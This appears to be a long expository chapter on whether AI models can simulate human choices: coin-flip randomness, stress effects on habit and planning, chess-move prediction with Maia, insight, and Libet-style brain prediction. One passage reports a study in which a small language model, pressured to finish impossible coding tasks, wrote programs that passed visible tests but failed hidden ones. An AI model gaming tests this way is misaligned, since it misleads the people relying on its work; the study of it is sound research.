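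People also give up random play when they see something to gain. In other blocks of Sundvall and Dyson's experiments, the computer followed a simple rule on 70% of rounds and played at random on the rest. Participants won 49% of rounds in one experiment and 47% in the other, although someone who knew the rule could have won 80%. Across both experiments, they made the best response 60% of the time after a win but only 43% after a loss. Because these participants were playing better, a forecaster who knew the computer's rule could have predicted them more accurately than the ones facing a random opponent.

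People's habits in one task may even reverse in another. Kleinberg and colleagues examined 29,864 sequences of throws from a Facebook rock-paper-scissors game. Players changed their throw 64% of the time, slightly less than the 67% expected from random play, whereas people imitating a coin had switched too often. The researchers had to let the theory's predicted bias change direction before it could fit the game, and even then the theory was only 6% complete at predicting the next throw.

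### Language models flipping coins

A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities using the softmax rule. A setting called temperature, the inverse of η in that rule, controls how random the choice is. If "heads" scores five points more than "tails", the model will answer "heads" 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96.6% of the time at 1.5. Raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer together, but "heads" remains more likely.

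*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg) tested six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. When asked for a single flip, Llama 3 answered "heads" all 660 times at temperatures from 0 to 1. In sequences of 20 flips, the models switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs, usually even more than people do. Most models' flips were also easier to predict than people's.

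Sharing these biases with people is not enough for the models to stand in for them. Even at higher temperatures, most models switched about five times in eight flips, or on 71% of the seven opportunities. If a forecaster used that rate to predict a person who switches 60% of the time, the squared error would be 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from assuming a fair coin. For Kleinberg's participants, who switched 52.7% of the time, it would be 0.284.

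Changes in the task also affect the models' biases differently from people's. In earlier research that Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite, 87% of people began with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did when the instructions mentioned tails first. Qwen 2 shifted in the opposite direction, beginning with heads 47% of the time when heads came first and 91% when tails did. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails on 65% of flips when it put spaces between them, but on only 38% when it left the spaces out. A researcher who tested only one version of the prompt could easily mistake an effect of formatting for a humanlike bias.

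Repeated runs of one model are also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with the same four flips, H T H H. A model that can run code can call a random number generator instead, but its flips will then lack the human habits that a simulation is supposed to reproduce.

Counting the strings people wrote works better for simulating a crowd on this task. A program that draws each eight-flip string as often as people wrote it will match the crowd's mix of strings, apart from sampling error. But it will not reproduce how one person's strings relate to each other, or how that person would change tactics after losing to an opponent.

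## Can a model reproduce what stress does to decisions?

A person who has just argued with her boss may choose differently than she would have an hour earlier, even with the same options. To a forecaster who doesn't know about the argument, the difference is choice noise. It becomes predictable only if stress changes choices in a regular way and the forecaster can tell that she is stressed. Psychologists have looked for such a pattern mainly in how stress affects the balance between habit and planning.

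Model-free control means repeating what worked before, and model-based control means planning with knowledge of how the situation works. The "model" in both names is the person's own understanding, not a computer program. Suppose a driver's shortcut was clear yesterday because of a public holiday. Under model-free control she takes it again today because it worked, whereas under model-based control she remembers why it was clear and takes another road. Planning takes more mental effort, so stress might push people towards habit.

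### The two-step task

Habit and planning often lead to the same choice, so researchers need a task in which the two lead to different choices. In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out. Those chances change during the game, but the 70% and 30% stay fixed, and the players know this.

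Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. Habit favours choosing A again, because A was followed by a win. Planning favours B, because B leads to the blue screen more reliably.

| What happened after choosing A | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | A | A |
| Unusual screen, win | A | B |
| Usual screen, no win | B | B |
| Unusual screen, no win | B | A |

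*How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact* (Friedel, Sebold and colleagues, 2017) turns this pattern into two scores. Suppose a player repeats her first choice 80%, 70%, 50% and 60% of the time in the four situations, from top to bottom. Her model-free score adds the two rates after wins and subtracts the two after losses, giving 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. Her model-based score adds the rates where planning favours repeating and subtracts the others, giving 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Across 95 healthy adults, both scores were positive on average, so people seem to use both habit and planning.

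A common way to describe the mixture is to give each option a planned value and a habitual value and take a weighted average:

V = w × V_planned + (1 − w) × V_habitual.

The weight w runs from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). If the best symbol on the pink screen pays out 75% of the time and the best on the blue screen 25%, A's planned value is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4. But if blue was the better screen until recently, A's habitual value may be 0.3 and B's 0.7 because of past wins.

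With w = 0.7, A is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 and B is worth 0.49, so the player slightly prefers A. If w drops to 0.3, the totals become 0.39 and 0.61, and she prefers B. Under the softmax rule with η = 5, her probability of choosing A falls from 52% to 25%. Stress could therefore reverse a choice by lowering w, without changing what the player knows about the game. Centaur's simulated players showed a human-like mixture on this task, but we can't infer from a realistic average how one person's mixture would shift under stress.

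### Hands in ice water

*Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (Park, Lee and Chey, 2017) tested this with 56 students. Half of them, chosen at random, held one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger filmed them. The others held a hand in warm water for one minute. Ten minutes later, everyone played 240 rounds of a two-step task in which the chances of a payout changed every 40 rounds without warning. The results come from 52 students because the researchers excluded four who made the same choice in more than 95% of rounds.

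The stressed students earned less and chose the better first symbol less often. To find out why, Park and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices. It updates the value of a first-stage symbol after each round by the rule

new value = γ × old value + Δ,

where γ is the share of the old value that survives and Δ is the push from the latest result. The model has separate pushes for habit and planning, and for wins and losses, which makes four in all. Stress changed only the habitual push after a round without a reward, and made students readier to abandon the symbol they had just chosen. It also raised γ, so new results counted for less and the students adapted more slowly.

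The mixture formula could not have shown this, because w falls in the same way whether planning gets weaker or habit gets stronger. Park and colleagues also did a simpler analysis, counting how often students repeated their first choice. Stress did not change the overall effect of winning, which is the mark of habit, but it did change the combined effect of winning and the type of screen, which is the mark of planning. These counts therefore suggest weaker planning, while the fitted model suggests stronger habit after losses. The unstressed students also tended to stick with a symbol after it had failed, so one could describe part of the stress effect as less stubbornness.

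An AI system that only had to simulate stressed players could learn directly from their choices without resolving this question. But this would work only if the effect recurred in other people.

### How consistent is the effect?

Friedel and colleagues studied stress from life events instead of ice water. Their 95 participants reported which of 43 events had happened to them in the past year. Each event has a fixed score, from 100 points for the death of a spouse to 11 for a minor violation of the law. Participants also took a test of cognitive speed, copying as many symbols as they could from a code table in two minutes.

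In a study by Friedel and colleagues, life stress had no significant overall effect on either habit or planning. Among slower participants, those with more stress relied more on habit and less on planning. Among faster participants the relationship was reversed, so a forecaster who assumed that stress always strengthens habit would have been wrong about them. But the evidence for this interaction is fairly weak. The p-values were 0.022 and 0.04, and they rose to 0.08 and 0.09 when the researchers divided participants into low-stress and high-stress groups. Tests of working memory, vocabulary and executive function showed no such interaction. The study also couldn't establish that stress caused the differences, because the life events weren't randomly assigned.

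Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, review the laboratory findings on stress and decisions and describe them as intricate. On the two-step task, Otto and colleagues found that people planned less the more their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, but only if they had low working memory capacity. Radenbach and colleagues found that acute stress had an effect only in combination with chronic stress. Van Timmeren and colleagues found no effect in healthy people, though their sample was small. In a more recent experiment, Wyckmans, Chatard and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of provoked stress on model-free and model-based reinforcement learning*, compared 62 healthy people with 55 patients who had alcohol use disorder. Social stress reduced planning in the healthy group but had less effect on the patients, who relied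 less on planning even without stress.

A role for working memory would make sense, because *Of goals and habits* describes an experiment in which people planned less when they had to hold other information in mind. But each of these studies found its effect under a different condition, such as low working memory or chronic stress. Stress may affect different people differently, or researchers who find no average effect may be looking for one in subgroups, where some differences will appear by chance.

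The early evidence from other tasks has not held up well. In two experiments from 2009 and 2010, Schwabe and Wolf taught people which symbols delivered chocolate milk and which delivered orange juice, then had them eat chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Afterwards, unstressed people chose the symbol for that flavour less often, but stressed people kept choosing it. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues repeated both experiments with larger groups (80 and 95 people) and found no such difference (*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, 2023). Their unstressed participants also kept choosing the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten, so the repeats could not show whether stress makes people act more out of habit.

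Zwosta and colleagues ran a clearer test with 129 people. Participants learned to press a particular key for each of eight pictures, seeing each picture 98 times. They then had to produce a certain colour on the screen, which sometimes required the other key. The old habits slowed people down and caused errors, but about equally in the stressed and unstressed groups. The data were about five times as likely if there was no difference between the groups as if there was one. Looking only at stressed people with a clear rise in cortisol did not change the result. All the participants were between 18 and 30, and the study did not measure working memory, so stress could still have an effect in older people or in those with low working memory capacity.

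The effects of stress on related decisions are no easier to predict. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of choices between less money now and more money later, found no effect overall. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, acute stress made decisions under uncertainty worse, but people who were generally more anxious may have coped better. An AI system shouldn't just lower w whenever someone is stressed, because the evidence doesn't support a single adjustment for everybody.

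### Telling a language model that time is short

A language model has no body to put under stress, so researchers usually have to describe stress in its prompt. The model may be able to explain the effects of stress, such as frightened people falling back on habits. Its own choices may also change when researchers tell it that it is under pressure. Neither result implies that it can predict how stress will change a given person's choices, which is what a forecaster needs.

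Time pressure is a good test case because it gives people less time to think, whereas a prompt that says time is short does not shorten a model's computation. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) used this difference in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, a study of how people and models judge whether someone has broken a rule. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest in brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a guest with filthy bare feet violates its purpose but not its wording.

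In an earlier experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose, and those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on its wording. When an action broke the rule's wording, the share of people who saw a violation rose by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after a delay. Nunes and colleagues gave language models similar cases, with a reminder that they had only four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15. The models replied with a single number either way, so the reminder could not change how much reasoning came before the answer.

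The reminder did not change the answers of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2 90B. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus partly matched the human pattern. When only the wording was broken, Gemini classified the case as a violation 54% of the time with the four-second reminder and 70% with the 15-second one. When only the purpose was broken, Claude 3 Opus shifted in the opposite direction from people. In a later test of four newer, smaller models, the reminder affected all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to purpose after a supposed delay, the reverse of the human effect. The shifts also varied with the prompt. Qwen 3's was significant in only two of six versions.

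Nunes and colleagues regard ignoring the reminder as a sign of competence, since a model that isn't short of time has no reason to answer as if it were. But a model meant to simulate hurried people fails if it ignores the reminder. Even a human-like shift may not show success, because the human results were published in 2023 and the model may have learned them from its training text.

Limiting how much a model can reason before it answers is a closer equivalent to time pressure. Nunes and colleagues set five recent models to low, medium and high reasoning effort, without mentioning time. Most showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on a rule's wording at higher effort, whereas people rely on it more when they have longer to think. But the settings may not have changed how much the models reasoned by much. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for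 only three of 24 answers at high effort.

### Angry scenes and urgent messages

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tried to put language models into an emotional state before a game. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The model then rated the scene's emotion for pleasantness and intensity. The ratings roughly matched where people place these emotions, so the models could describe emotions fairly well.

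The model played the Iowa Gambling Task, the four-deck card game, with the scene still in its prompt. In an earlier experiment, people in a happy mood had improved faster in the early rounds. Ho and colleagues found no significant average effect of emotion on how well the models played. They used four small models and 18 games per condition, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Anger changed how some of the models played. Given only a list of past results, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene than after a neutral start. GPT-oss-20b settled later in the same set-up, so whether anger seems to make language models rigid depends on which model a researcher tests. Neither change led to reliably better or worse play.

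*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) reports larger effects from the emotional tone of a message. Usman gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, each used in 20 conversations.

| Follow-up message | Replies with shortcut language | Replies admitting the problem |
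|---|---|---|
| Calm: give the most truthful answer | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Shame: others managed this easily | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Threat: the project will be cut | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Urgency: the system is down | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Pressure: a narrow shortcut is acceptable | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The message with the largest effect explicitly allowed a shortcut, and Usman concludes that permission to cut corners mattered more than general stress. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because he classified the replies by searching for certain words. "Narrow shortcut" counted as shortcut language and also appeared in the pressure message, so a model that repeated the message would have raised the count. A stricter measure counted programs that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. This happened in three of 20 conversations after the pressure message and in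 none after the calm one.

These experiments show that words about stress can affect a model's output, as many other changes to a prompt can. The direction of the effect depends on the model and the wording, so such prompts are an unreliable way to simulate stressed people. None of the experiments compared the change in a model's output with the change in a particular stressed person.

### Predicting how one person changes

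Most stress experiments cannot show how an individual changes, because they assign each participant to either the stressed or the unstressed group. Suppose the average w is 0.6 in the unstressed group and 0.5 in the stressed group. Stress may have lowered everyone's w by 0.1, or lowered it by 0.4 in a quarter of people and left the rest unchanged. Both cases produce the same group averages, but the best forecast for a new person differs between them.

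To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test the same people with and without stress, half in each order so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. They also need several unstressed sessions per person, because a person's w may vary from day to day for other reasons. A baseline matters because stressed participants in the experiment by Zwosta and colleagues responded more slowly in the final test, but had already been slower before the stress procedure began.

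Physiological data would help to establish who was stressed and when. Zwosta and colleagues put one group through a stress procedure, but 12 of the 63 people they could classify by cortisol showed no substantial rise, while seven of the 65 controls did. A model trained to treat the first group as "stressed" and the second as "calm" would therefore learn from some misleading labels. Cortisol levels also depend on when they are measured. In the second experiment by Smeets and colleagues, cortisol was no higher in the stressed group immediately after the ice water, but it was clearly higher 20 minutes later. A useful dataset would include repeated measurements of cortisol and heart rate, together with each person's choices, working memory and chronic stress.

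A model probably can't reproduce what stress does to decisions from hormone levels alone. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review of drug experiments, found that stimulating the body's fast adrenaline response did not affect people's aversion to risk or losses, or their choices between sooner and later rewards. This is only indirect evidence, because drugs don't reproduce the whole stress response. Radenbach and colleagues tested the same people with and without stress, and found that those whose cortisol reacted strongly to stress balanced habit and planning differently from the others even in the unstressed session. A strong cortisol response may therefore reflect a person's general traits as well as the immediate effect of stress.

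Centaur and Cross-Centaur cannot use such measurements unless somebody writes them into the transcript. Other trained models can work with physiological data directly. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports an experiment that used pattern recognition to detect traces of responses and expected outcomes in brain activity. Acute stress weakened the outcome traces and strengthened the response traces, which fits a shift towards habit. The experiment measured how stress affects learning but was not meant to predict how a particular person's choices would change.

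A fair test of such a forecast would give two models the same record of a person's unstressed choices, give only one of them her physiological data, and compare their errors in predicting her choices under stress. The physiological data would probably help most in the first few rounds, before her new choices show how she is playing, as the transcripts from other tasks did for Cross-Centaur.

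## Can a model capture intuition and sudden insight?

Quick decisions can also be very good. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why, shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, but he had sensed only that the room was too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire he thought he was fighting. A fast judgement is an intuition if the person cannot say what it is based on. An insight is a sudden solution to a problem the person was stuck on, such as when someone in the shower realises the answer to a puzzle. People can usually explain the solution, but not how it came to mind.

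### Expert intuition as recognition

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put back about 16 pieces at the first attempt and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have memorized thousands of familiar groups of pieces, and that seeing one can bring a good move to mind before the player calculates anything. Simon later argued that intuition in general is simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation prompts the expert to recall information that supplies the answer.

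Recognition is only as reliable as the experience behind it. In 2009, Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who had long studied skilled experts, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares meets neither very well, even when the person picking them feels confident.

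A neural network trained on examples is a natural candidate for modelling this kind of recognition. It can take in a chess position and give each move a probability in a single pass, without working out what might follow, and it contains no readable list of reasons. People's intuitions don't have to be right for a network to imitate them. A share picker's hunches may be useless for predicting the market but still follow a pattern that a network could learn.

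### Predicting human chess moves

Chess engines such as Stockfish search through possible moves and replies to find the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues instead trained a set of networks called Maia to predict the move a person would play, including mistakes. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website that rates every player, sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band.

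Each network did best on players near its own band, correctly predicting 51% to 53% of their moves. An average position offers more than 30 legal moves. Stockfish matched people's moves at most 41% of the time, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, at most 46%.

Weakening a chess engine did not make it better at predicting human moves. Stockfish's best accuracy was 39% at a search depth of 1, 35% at a depth of 5 and 41% at a depth of 15, where depth counts single moves by either player. The strongest versions were usually the best at predicting even weak players' moves, perhaps because weak players often find the obvious good moves too. But beyond a depth of 11, playing better hardly improved the engine's predictions, and no version came close to Maia's accuracy.

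Maia predicts moves without searching. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This fits the recognition account, but it doesn't show that people never calculate, because a search for the best move shifts the prediction towards moves that people overlook. Allie, a later model, used a search that stays closer to human play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which Allie scored 55.9% with the search and 55.7% without it.

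The nine Maia networks learned separately, so their predictions could be erratic. One network might predict that players at its level would find a good move, while the network for the next level up predicted a terrible mistake. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. It also gave the moves people played a typical probability of about 0.25, up from 0.21 for the best of the older networks.

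Monroe and colleagues' own model, Maia-3, also takes the seven previous positions as input. The best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but a person may be following a plan. Including the earlier positions raised accuracy. On the same test, Maia-3 scored 57.1%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. *Matilda* (2026) separately found that Maia-3 predicted 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by those rated 2500 to 2800. No model could get close to 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

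Tailoring a model to an individual player has improved its predictions only a little so far. The personalised networks in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) predicted both good and bad moves better than Maia, but only for players with about 5,000 games on record. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) needed just 20 games, because it starts from a similar player whose habits the network has already learned. It raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training on individual players' games raised the average accuracy of Maia-2 by only 0.5%.

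Accuracy figures also don't show whether a network has human blind spots. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which studies human-machine chess teams and is unrelated to the Centaur model, compared Maia's moves with Leela's. Like people, Maia favoured captures and checks over quieter moves, but it did not share people's reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### When the clock is running out

A player with a few seconds left has little time to calculate, so recognition should matter more. The Maia models are weakest here because their developers left out all moves after a player fell below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which had access to the players' clocks. That network was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate over all positions. When players had less than 5% of their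 starting time left, and were taking 1.2 seconds per move on average, it matched 59.1% of their moves, compared with 56.6% for the other network.

The clock input also made the network's mistakes more like people's. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions the same but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the rate for the network with the clock fell to 9.0%. Telling language models that time was short did not consistently have this kind of effect. The network with the clock had learned from 1.8 billion positions what people do as their time runs out, which is much better training for this task than written descriptions of time pressure.

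### What a simulated beginner still knows

A chess master and Maia can both go straight from a position to a likely move, but they learn very differently. According to Tang and colleagues, a typical person takes about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games. At that rate, a person would need nearly 4,000 years of non-stop play to get through the 169 million games in Maia-2's training data.

Maia-2 and human chess players may also make mistakes for different reasons. On the recognition account, a beginner misses a threat because they haven't learned the pattern. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of Maia-2. They chose positions where it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one, then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The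 classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. The network therefore still had information about the threat when it played like a beginner.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2's simulated beginner is therefore more like a stronger player who sees a threat but fails to act on it than a novice who has never learned to see it.

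This may not be true of every kind of chess knowledge. Tang and colleagues examined a broader judgement, how good the whole position is, and found that Maia-2's internal activity reflected it better at higher ratings. Jiao and colleagues also did not test human beginners, who may register more than their moves suggest. But a teacher who used Maia-2 to find out what a beginner knows could be misled even if the model predicted all the beginner's moves, because the two can arrive at the same move through different processes.

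### How a gradual process could produce a sudden answer

Insight needs a different kind of model, because a person at an impasse does not recognise anything useful. The student research proposal *Are insight problems really different from noninsight problems?* (Melissen, 2012) cites a 1993 definition of an insight problem as one that an average person can solve but will probably get stuck on, and where persistence will probably lead to an "aha" experience. In the nine-dot puzzle, for example, people have to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most assume that the lines must stay inside the square, but the instructions don't say so, and the puzzle can be solved only if the lines go outside it.

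One explanation of sudden insight is that reading a problem activates related ideas in memory, and the activation spreads along the links between them. Strong links bring familiar but wrong ideas to mind first. The right idea has weaker links, so its activation builds more slowly, outside awareness. The person notices it only when its activation passes a threshold, so a gradual process can feel sudden.

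In 2010, the cognitive scientists Sébastien Hélie and Ron Sun turned a theory of this kind into a working simulation. The simulation has an explicit part, which applies rules that a person could state, and an implicit part, a neural network that works with looser associations. Both parts produce answers, which the simulation combines, using the softmax rule to convert their strengths into probabilities. The highest probability is its confidence. The simulation gives an answer if the confidence passes a threshold; otherwise, it feeds the result back into both parts and repeats the process.

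Suppose three possible answers have strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and only the weakest is correct. With η = 1, the highest probability is 41%. If the threshold is 80%, the simulation is at an impasse. Further rounds might raise the correct answer's strength to 3.2 while the others stay the same. Its probability would then be 83%, and the simulation would produce an answer for the first time, although that answer's strength had been building up all along. Hélie and Sun explain incubation, the benefit of taking a break from a problem, by assuming that the implicit part keeps processing the problem while the explicit part handles something else.

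The simulation reproduced several published results. In one experiment, people who tried twice to recall a set of items remembered more of the items they had missed if they had a break between attempts. In another, people solved fewer insight problems when they had to describe their thinking, an effect the simulation produces by giving the explicit part more weight. But these results are group averages, and Hélie and Sun already knew them when they set up the simulations. The theory can explain the results, but matching them was an easier test than predicting new ones.

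### Misleading clues and "aha" moments in language models

Psychologists call getting stuck on a wrong idea fixation. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested language models for it with puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Each puzzle has 16 clues that belong in four groups of four, and some clues are deliberately misleading. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest a group of historical figures, but the puzzle has no such group. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved at most seven of 494 puzzles, while the show's contestants had solved 285.

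Alavi Naeini and colleagues then swapped groups between puzzles, which broke up many of the misleading combinations, and GPT-4 solved up to 68. They also built new puzzles with no red herrings but also simpler categories, and it solved up to 471. Misleading clues therefore explain part of GPT-4's failure, but it still failed on most of the shuffled puzzles, and many clues needed detailed knowledge of British culture. Without human results for the altered puzzles, we can't tell whether the red herrings hurt GPT-4 more than they hurt people. The researchers also limited its replies to 144 tokens, which left little room to try different groups. The scores are a poor guide to how well newer models that reason at length before answering would do.

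Reasoning models sometimes write "wait, let's re-evaluate" partway through a problem and then change their approach. The developers of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, highlighted these passages as "aha" moments. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether the changes help by examining more than a million attempts at problems, mostly by small models at various stages of training. About 6.3% of attempts contained a change of approach. For the smallest model, 2.6% of attempts with a change were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

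That comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than 80% of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On maths problems, the model was right in 14% of attempts with a change and 33% of attempts without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between problems, the gap was about 8 percentage points. On cryptic crosswords, attempts with a change were correct more often, at 20% compared with 10%, but this difference was not significant after the same adjustment.

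Telling the model to think again was more useful than waiting for it to do so, and raised its accuracy on maths from 32% to 41%. A phrase such as "wait" is therefore poor evidence that a model has just found the answer. The study could have missed changes of approach that the models did not put into words. It also did not test people on the same problems, and their changes of approach might not have been right much more often.

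### Predicting the moment of insight

None of these tests required a model to predict when a particular person would solve a problem. Such a forecast could give the probability, for each minute, that someone who is still stuck will find the solution in that minute. If 100 people are stuck after five minutes and 20 of them solve the problem in the sixth, a forecaster who knows nothing else should give each of them a 20% chance. A model of insight would have to do better by identifying who is close to the solution. In a threshold model, how close a person is depends on how strongly they associate the problem with the right idea and with the wrong ones. Their failed attempts might indicate the strength of these associations.

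Collecting the data would be difficult. Melissen points out that asking people to press a button at the moment of insight could reveal what the experiment is about and change how they approach the problem. The alternative is to use problems where the solution immediately follows the insight, and record when people find the solution.

Repeating the test is harder still. A chess player's record can contain thousands of decisions, including several in the same position, but a person can discover the trick to the nine-dot puzzle only once. Researchers therefore can't measure how much of the timing is choice noise by giving the same person the same puzzle again. Some of it may well be noise. Hélie and Sun's simulation selects ideas partly at random, so it can take longer on one run than on another from the same starting knowledge.

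## Can a decision be predicted before the person is aware of it?

The reasons people give for their choices are sometimes wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. About 40% of shoppers picked the pair on the far right, and about 12% picked the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

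In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they defended a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a more extreme version in people with brain damage, who may explain an action with reasons unrelated to what triggered it.

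Critics note that a shopper who works from left to right may come to prefer the last pair she handles. If that pair feels softer to her, "it felt softer" is a true report of her experience, even though it leaves out the effect of position. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers find such effects by comparing many people, which no single participant can do. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. The experiments with swapped photographs may mainly test memory and attention, since a participant who forgets which face she chose may still have known her reasons when she chose it. The experiments show that people can be wrong about why they did something without noticing, but not how often this happens in choices they care about.

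Reviews by the stocking shoppers would mention softness but never position, so a language model trained on them would not learn that position affected the choices. Sensible explanations like these may be another reason such models tend to treat people as rational. A record of the choices would show the effect if it also included the positions of the stockings.

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) describes an experiment with higher stakes, in which participants heard a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were nearby. A model could learn this pattern from behaviour, whatever reasons people gave for not helping.

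### Libet's clock

Brain recordings might reveal a cause of a person's action that she can't report, possibly before she acts. In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the experiment that made this idea famous. Participants watched a clock and flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, then said what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements.

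According to Shepherd, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while participants reported an urge to move about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing a movement at least 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of wanting to make it.

This gap depends on people's reports of when they intended to move, which are easy to shift. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes an experiment in which Banks and Isham played a sound 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the sound came, the later people said they had intended to press, although the intention must have come before the sound. The clock may also affect the brain signal. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, report that the readiness potential starts earlier when people pay attention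 to their decisions, and that a similar signal can appear before people decide not to move. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move at some point, so only the exact moment was undecided.

Libet's result relies on the readiness potential, which researchers find by aligning recordings of many movements at the moment of movement and averaging them. The result is not a forecast, because a forecaster must judge from one stretch of brain activity whether a movement will follow.

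### Predicting left or right

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to predict which of two buttons a person would press (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*). Participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, and watched a letter that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they pressed the left or right button, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and reported forming 89% of their intentions in the last second before the press.

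The researchers trained a pattern classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of brain activity apart. For example, two neighbouring spots in the brain might have average readings of 5.1 and 4.9 before a left press, and 4.9 and 5.1 before a right press. The total is 10 either way, so the classifier can't distinguish the presses by overall activity, but it can by the difference between the spots. It learns such differences from some of the presses and then predicts the others from the scans alone.

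Soon and colleagues did this for each brain region and each moment before the decision. Seven seconds before people reported deciding, the pattern in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted which button they would press. Because changes in blood oxygen lag behind brain activity, the activity may have occurred up to 10 seconds before the reported decision.

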